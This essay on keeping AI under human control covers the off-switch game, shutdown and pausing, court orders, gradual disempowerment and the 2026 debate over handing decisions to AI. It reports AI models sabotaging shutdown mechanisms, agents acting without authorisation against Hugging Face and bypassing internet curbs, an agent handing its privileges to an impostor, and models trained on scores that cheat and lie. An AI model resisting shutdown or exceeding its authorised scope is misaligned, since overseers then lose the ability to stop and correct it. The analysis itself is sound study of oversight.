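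Many organisations will probably have to make the same change. If an office's agents take 1,200 actions in a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer would need ten hours to check them all. She could check 60 random actions in half an hour, but if only one action mattered, she would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. She would do better to check the 60 actions that are hardest to undo, if software could reliably identify them.

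### The off-switch game

In all these cases, the machine let its overseers intervene. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a capable machine would have a reason to do so. They argue that a machine could resist being turned off even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. Their solution is to make the machine pursue what a person wants while remaining uncertain what that is.

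In the off-switch game, a robot has thought of an action and can take it at once without consulting the human, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth zero. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the value as a random draw made before the game begins.

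Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The robot can then compare its options:

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) | 8.5 |
| Waits for an overseer who never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Waits for an overseer who errs 10% of the time | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−5) | 8.05 |

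With a perfect overseer, the robot gains 0.5 by waiting, because she stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

The robot does better to bypass the overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time. Her wrongly stopping good actions reduces the expected value of waiting by 0.9, while her letting bad ones through reduces it by only 0.05. If her error rate is *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 9.5*e*, so it beats acting at once only if she errs less than about 5.3 per cent of the time. But the robot should tolerate more mistakes when it is less sure that the action is good. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad, acting at once is worth 2.5 and waiting for the same overseer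 is worth 4.25.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule a person. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot could wrongly conclude that its adult owner is like the toddler. If it is too confident about what she wants, it will treat her corrections as errors.

A different problem is that an overseer who approves nearly everything gives little protection, even if the off switch works and nobody resists it. Suppose she never stops a good action but catches only 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, the same share as the testers of Claude Code. Waiting for her is worth 8.568, so the robot still has a small reason to defer, but she provides less than a seventh of the protection that a perfect overseer would.

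The model makes large assumptions: the robot aims only to benefit the human, she has some idea of what the action is worth, her switch works, and waiting does no harm. It also assumes that the game is played only once and that her decision is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Designers also cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

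Developers do not know how to ensure that a language model has the aim the game assumes. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials of 13 models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97 per cent of runs, sometimes after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. But the situations were artificial. In a set of more realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent, among the lowest for any misbehaviour tested. Perez also reports a case of too much obedience, in which a stranger changed his display name to the owner's and an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

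People can stop an AI agent without the model's cooperation. Ordinary software carries out the model's requests, as Perez points out, so people can halt the agent by closing its email account or cancelling its password. To do this in time, they must know that the agent is running, control the accounts it uses, and act before it has done the damage.

### A faulty tool or an agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted without authorisation against the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing whose they were. OpenAI identified them as its own four days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

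Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that this was a failure of the test and of the people who ran it. He considers AI systems very general tools that can do a lot of damage but have no goals of their own. He compared them to a toy that a child chokes on, which can surprise its maker but has no intentions. He thinks talk of rogue agents diverts attention from the company's incompetence and negligence.

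Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, disagreed in a series of public lectures later that year, speaking for himself. He argued that developers train models to want high scores, and that such models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He thought the incident had unfolded almost as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

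Kaplan is right that people at OpenAI decided to run the test and chose its safeguards, so calling the agents independent does not excuse the company. His comparison with the toy is less convincing, because an agent in the thin sense can look for another route when someone blocks the first, which a toy cannot do once its small parts are removed. Christiano takes this difference seriously, but the two things he says were missing are a large part of what an attempted takeover would involve. He also thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high, but admits that he has no model or comparable past events from which to calculate it.

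Others place AI between the two. Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* reports that Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School described a continuum from autocorrect to an agent with a name and a personality. For control, however, what an agent can access matters much more than whether it has a name and a personality. Kaplan's and Christiano's accounts both imply that OpenAI had lost act-level control and that its design control had not been good enough to prevent the harm. The victim had stopping control for several days.

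### Pauses, withdrawals and shelved releases

OpenAI then showed that it could stop some of its own work. In August it put a two-week pause on training that used rewards to prepare its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). After a new incident on 20 September, it stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

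OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic, which had reported incidents of its own, stopped some cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

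These decisions are good evidence against the idea that AI development is already beyond anyone's power to stop, because training stopped when managers ordered it. But the August pause came a month after the agents had acted against Hugging Face, too late to prevent that harm. The shelved release is better evidence that people can stop AI, because OpenAI's staff found the problem before the public could use the model. Even so, the companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and the September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run.

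The United States government had already stopped two models in June. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from a more restricted one, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block a method people had used to get around the safeguards.

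Perez uses this episode to distinguish the ability to stop a system from the authority to do so. Anthropic could cut off access quickly because the models ran on computers that it controlled or rented. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot cut off access this way. But the government did not publish the order or state its legal basis, and Anthropic disputed that the evidence justified it. The order also affected far more people than it named. The withdrawal shows that a government can effectively control a widely used model without a clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

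### Court orders and the cost of stopping

Courts can stop a harmful activity with an *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Before granting one early in a case, an American judge usually considers who is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, which side an order would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. The judge can order a company to switch off an AI agent without deciding whether it is a tool, because the order binds the people who run the agent. Agencies can issue similar orders. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had developed from users' photographs.

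An injunction can prevent damage, which liability often cannot do because it mostly matters afterward. But a judge needs evidence, and the company may hold most of it. Perez thinks existing institutions are fairly good at stopping harm that is already visible, but weaker when many small harms add up before anyone brings a case or when a catastrophe happens too fast for a court to consider it.

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, he had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he analysed, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, someone could often have intervened in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring but lacked clear legal authority, while in cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents, people more often lacked the technical means.

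The 80 per cent figure needs some caution. People report incidents to such a database because something went wrong, so it probably leaves out many systems that someone stopped early. Language models also classified the incidents, although Perez fixed the procedure in advance. His survey of the law is less open to this objection. Of forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from several countries, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again.

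Perez wants companies to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, such as its accounts, its tools and the computers it runs on. He would give public authorities emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence. He also warns that stopping can do harm. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a particular order, because an abrupt halt could cause the leak they are trying to prevent. Stopping one train affects others on the line. Similarly, an AI agent may have given half-finished work to programs run by several companies, and some of those programs could carry on after the agent has stopped.

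When very many people use a system, the disruption caused by stopping it makes shutdown a collective problem. Kolt has warned that shutting down AI agents may be "costly or impractical" where the stakes are high, and Christiano explained in his lectures why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. If a hospital suspects that its scheduling agent is unsafe, switching it off will certainly delay operations, while the danger is uncertain and may fall mostly on others.

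Suppose ten companies use the same risky agent. Each gains 3 by using it, but each company's use also imposes an expected loss of 1 on each of the ten, including itself. A company that keeps using the agent gains 3 and adds 1 to its own losses, so it is better off by 2 whatever the others do. If all ten do this, each gains 3 and loses 10, leaving it 7 worse off than if all had stopped. Each company still controls its own agent and could switch it off at any time, but to stop together they need a rule that binds all of them, or some other way to trust that the rest will stop too.

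AI developers face similar pressure, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. This could slow the release of new systems, but a government that wanted to shut down one already in use would still have to consider everyone who relied on it. Perez therefore also recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI. A hospital whose staff can still schedule operations by hand could obey a stop order the same day, while one that had dismissed those staff would have a strong reason to ask the judge for more time.

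## Giving up control by handing decisions over, from 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could end up like the hospital that has dismissed its schedulers, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
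2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. AI can replace much of this work and thought. As it does, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where money or power already rewards harming people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others, since companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
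6. So people could permanently lose the ability to direct events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

In the United States, payments for labour make up around 60 per cent of the economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Most consumers have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, businesses would sell more to whoever still had money, including companies buying electricity and computers for AI. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task. If the model is right, several years of rising wages would not show that the danger had passed.

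The argument about governments draws on research about *rentier states*, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, 80 of it from people's work. A strike that stops half of this work costs it 40, so it would do better to make a concession that costs 20. If taxes on AI companies supply 90 of the 100 and people's work only 10, the same strike costs 5, and the government would do better to refuse. Governments also need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders, and replacing them with machines that always obeyed would remove this check.

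The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and later models from other companies, trained on those posts, could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another, but it was mostly people who spread this one, because they found Sydney interesting.

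None of the six steps requires AI to want anything. The argument works equally well whether AI is an agent or a tool that does exactly what its owner tells it to. Every company could have full control of its own systems while society lost collective control of the result. The tool argument is that humanity controls AI because users control their tools. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this follows, without disputing that AI is a tool.

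### Owners, voters and oil

Rob Wiblin, interviewing David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people would presumably own the AI systems and receive the profits. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to help starving people in a rich economy.

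The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares, so owning shares would protect some people much better than others. Everyone else would depend on the state to tax the profits and distribute them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem to the state, which would then have economic power over its citizens instead of depending on them. The question about elections is harder to answer, because pensioners already live largely on payments from the state and politicians still compete for their votes. But pensioners have this influence because elections still decide who governs, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or obedience would find elections easier to ignore.

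The evidence from oil is also mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that greater dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. However, even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers and officials, so their history can't show what would happen without them.

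*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response posted online, guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. It also asks whether people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas the danger of an AI takeover or a coup may become apparent too late. Slow change does have that advantage, but people can notice a problem and still be unable to fix it by acting separately, like the ten companies that would all be better off if they all stopped using a risky agent. "Gradual" may not mean slow, either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses the word only in contrast to a sudden takeover, and doesn't expect the process to take that many years.

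Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecast itself, because they expect people to keep control as AI slowly spreads. But they don't claim, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, to know what comes after the world they describe, so they and Kulveit may partly be writing about different periods.

### The dispute over a "handover"

In the autumn of 2026, executives of competing AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should hand society over to AI. Dean Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already accepted much of Kulveit's reasoning about states. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the August post that launched his team's blog, Ball (2026) wrote that political power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that people could be on their way to losing that power even while they still vote.

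On 22 October Ball gave a lecture at Harvard, which he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*. OpenAI published it on its website with a note that the views are his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than people could. Human managers would only slow the company down, so competition would push them to step aside, and in time the market might serve machines as much as people. Ball thinks many people in the industry expect something like this but rarely say so. He told his audience that people in the industry expect it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

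Ball argues against inevitability by pointing out that people who believed in it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. This suggests that AI replaces people more slowly than its abilities would imply. It is weaker evidence about how the process ends, particularly if wages rise before they fall. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and that if autonomous companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

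He defends human primacy by arguing that people built civilisation, so it should remain theirs even if AI systems take part in it. The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, agreed with his conclusion but objected that this "human chauvinism" doesn't explain what is valuable about human rule. It also suspected that his job at a company selling AI kept him from offering a better account. That suspicion doesn't refute his argument, but the objection has some force, because building something doesn't always entitle people to run it forever. A better reason for human rule may be that people have to live with the decisions.

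On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that, according to unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told *The New York Times* in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

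Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he again rejected government by AI. He thought automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software could save many lives, but that society might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors.

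His distinction between government and automation is clear for driving a car, but much of governing also consists of tasks. A minister might ask one AI system to draft a bill, another to summarise the objections and a third to forecast the cost. She has automated three tasks but still decides whether to introduce the bill. If she can't judge any of the results without asking another system, though, her decision may add little. Kulveit and colleagues expect governance to shift in this way, with elections and ministers still in place. Amodei's rule would forbid a parliament to appoint an AI as ruler, but it doesn't limit how many of these tasks can be handed to AI.

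Anthropic faces the same difficulty in its own work. Amodei wrote that he did not expect that Claude could safely build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision, but The Straits Times observes that he did not say where the line should be. Anthropic stated in documents for its stock-market listing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next.

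Other executives had spoken before the Axios article appeared. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Both companies compete with Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading about a week before the article. Amodei in turn accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*. Altman's public statements have also differed over time. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts his promise in May 2026 to build tools, "not entities to replace" people, with a 2017 post in which he proposed that people merge with machines to avoid fading away. Each company had a commercial reason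 to present itself as the one that would keep humans in charge, though none of this shows that anyone was insincere.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the AI industry in his newsletter thezvi, thinks Amodei's denial matches what Amodei has said publicly before. He complains that no company has a workable alternative to a handover, and sums this up as "The Plan is No Plan". As far as he can tell, every proposed alternative is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI.

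One proposal he examines, from the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, is to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak concedes that this will not succeed on the current path. Mowshowitz adds that it would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to impose. This supports the charge against at least one serious plan. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Still, the lack of a finished plan doesn't make a handover inevitable, since governments have often started to regulate a danger before they knew how to remove it.

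### Where machines decide better

People have long divided work between themselves and machines, and in 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does best, as The Straits Times recalls. Supporters of handing over more decisions usually begin with driving. They argue that once the evidence shows driverless cars are safer, people should drive much less or not at all. Researchers employed by Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The distance was too short to compare deaths, because American drivers have only a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. But if the advantage holds up, refusing to use such cars would lead to more deaths.

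A social-media post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #175* describes a medical system, cleared by the American regulator, whose agents adjust patients' medication and order laboratory tests under a doctor's oversight. One reply predicted that within ten years it would seem absurd to require a doctor's presence for this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that people are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to AI that shared their aims could be a grave mistake. Such AI might even give people more effective control, just as a good pilot gives passengers a better chance of reaching their chosen destination.

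The case for handing decisions to AI is much stronger for tasks with an agreed goal than for government. The comparison with a pilot works because the passengers agree on where they are going. Similarly, nearly everyone wants fewer car crashes, so researchers can tell which driver is better by counting crashes. But citizens disagree about how much to tax the rich or how many immigrants to admit, and counting good results can't settle what they should want. Even an AI system that could forecast the effects of each policy extremely well would have no neutral way to choose between them.

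Amodei's argument from legitimacy applies even when people agree on the goal. He says people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he doubts the long-standing claim that autocracies make better and faster decisions. On this view, a government needs the right to decide as well as the ability to decide well, and it gets that right from the people it governs. "Never" is strong, since most people would accept some loss of self-government to prevent a catastrophe. But the argument explains why a wise ruler whom nobody chose and nobody can remove would still wrong the people it ruled.

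Handing over a task can also make people worse at it. Trials have generally found that AI helps doctors detect more growths during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. If the doctors' skills did decline, they are becoming less able to replace the AI they supervise. Companies and students also have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, so skills could start to decline before AI is ready to replace them.

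### Delegation that people can take back

People who choose to hand over decisions are often exercising control, not losing it. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates because ministers expected the Bank to make better decisions. Ministers gave up control of each decision, but they still set the inflation target and can give the Bank orders in an emergency. Parliament can also change the law, and voters can elect a government that would take the decision back.

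The reply is much weaker when a decision is permanent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom cannot include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the seller gives up all freedom after that single act. A society that voted to give AI permanent authority would exercise control only once, and would also bind children who had no say. In a gradual transfer, there may never be such a vote. Each company or ministry hands over one task for a sensible reason, as in Winner's reverse adaptation, and nobody decides on the whole transfer. Commercial pressure toward AI that acts makes each step more likely, but it doesn't turn the steps into a collective choice.

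A law can also look revocable when it is not. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws for four years. By July the Nazis were the only legal party, and when the four years ended, a parliament of Nazis renewed the power. The expiry date was useless because the cabinet had used its new power to remove everyone who might have enforced it.

People sometimes have good reasons to make delegated power hard to take back. If ministers could dismiss judges at any time, the judges would give citizens little protection against those ministers, and someone might want an AI system to have similar independence. But countries that protect judges usually keep a slow way to remove them or change the constitution. A slow process can prevent rash decisions and still let people correct a mistake, which they could not do if the delegation were irreversible.

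Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence, proposes a practical test. Operators should demonstrate under stress that they can withdraw an AI system's authority from every process it has passed work to, that independent records confirm this, and that they can carry on essential functions without the system. In its hypothetical example, a military logistics system acknowledges an order to stop, but another agent continues to redirect shipments through a separate service. The operator believes the authority has ended because that is what the screen shows. The test doesn't require anyone to know what the system intended.

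The piece also describes a case in which people successfully withdrew AI agents. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and their developers had switched off some safeguards. The institute could stop quickly partly because nobody depended on what the agents were doing. The same was largely true when OpenAI paused training, so neither case shows how easily people could withdraw a system that runs a port or pays pensions.

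For such systems, it would be more informative to track how much worse the service gets over time when the AI is withdrawn. Suppose a city lets AI dispatch its ambulances, and human dispatchers take over for one night every three months. An ambulance takes eight minutes on average with AI. Without it, the average is nine minutes in the first year and fifteen in the third. The city still has the same legal power to withdraw the system, but doing so now adds seven minutes per call instead of one. If officials cancel the exercise because it has become too dangerous, they have good evidence that they can no longer take the decision back.

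Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how far AI has replaced human influence, for instance by the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people have delegated, but not whether they could reverse it. A country that let AI make nearly all its routine decisions could still take them back if it kept trained staff and independent records. Another country might delegate only its response to a missile attack, yet be unable to reverse that decision, the most important of all.
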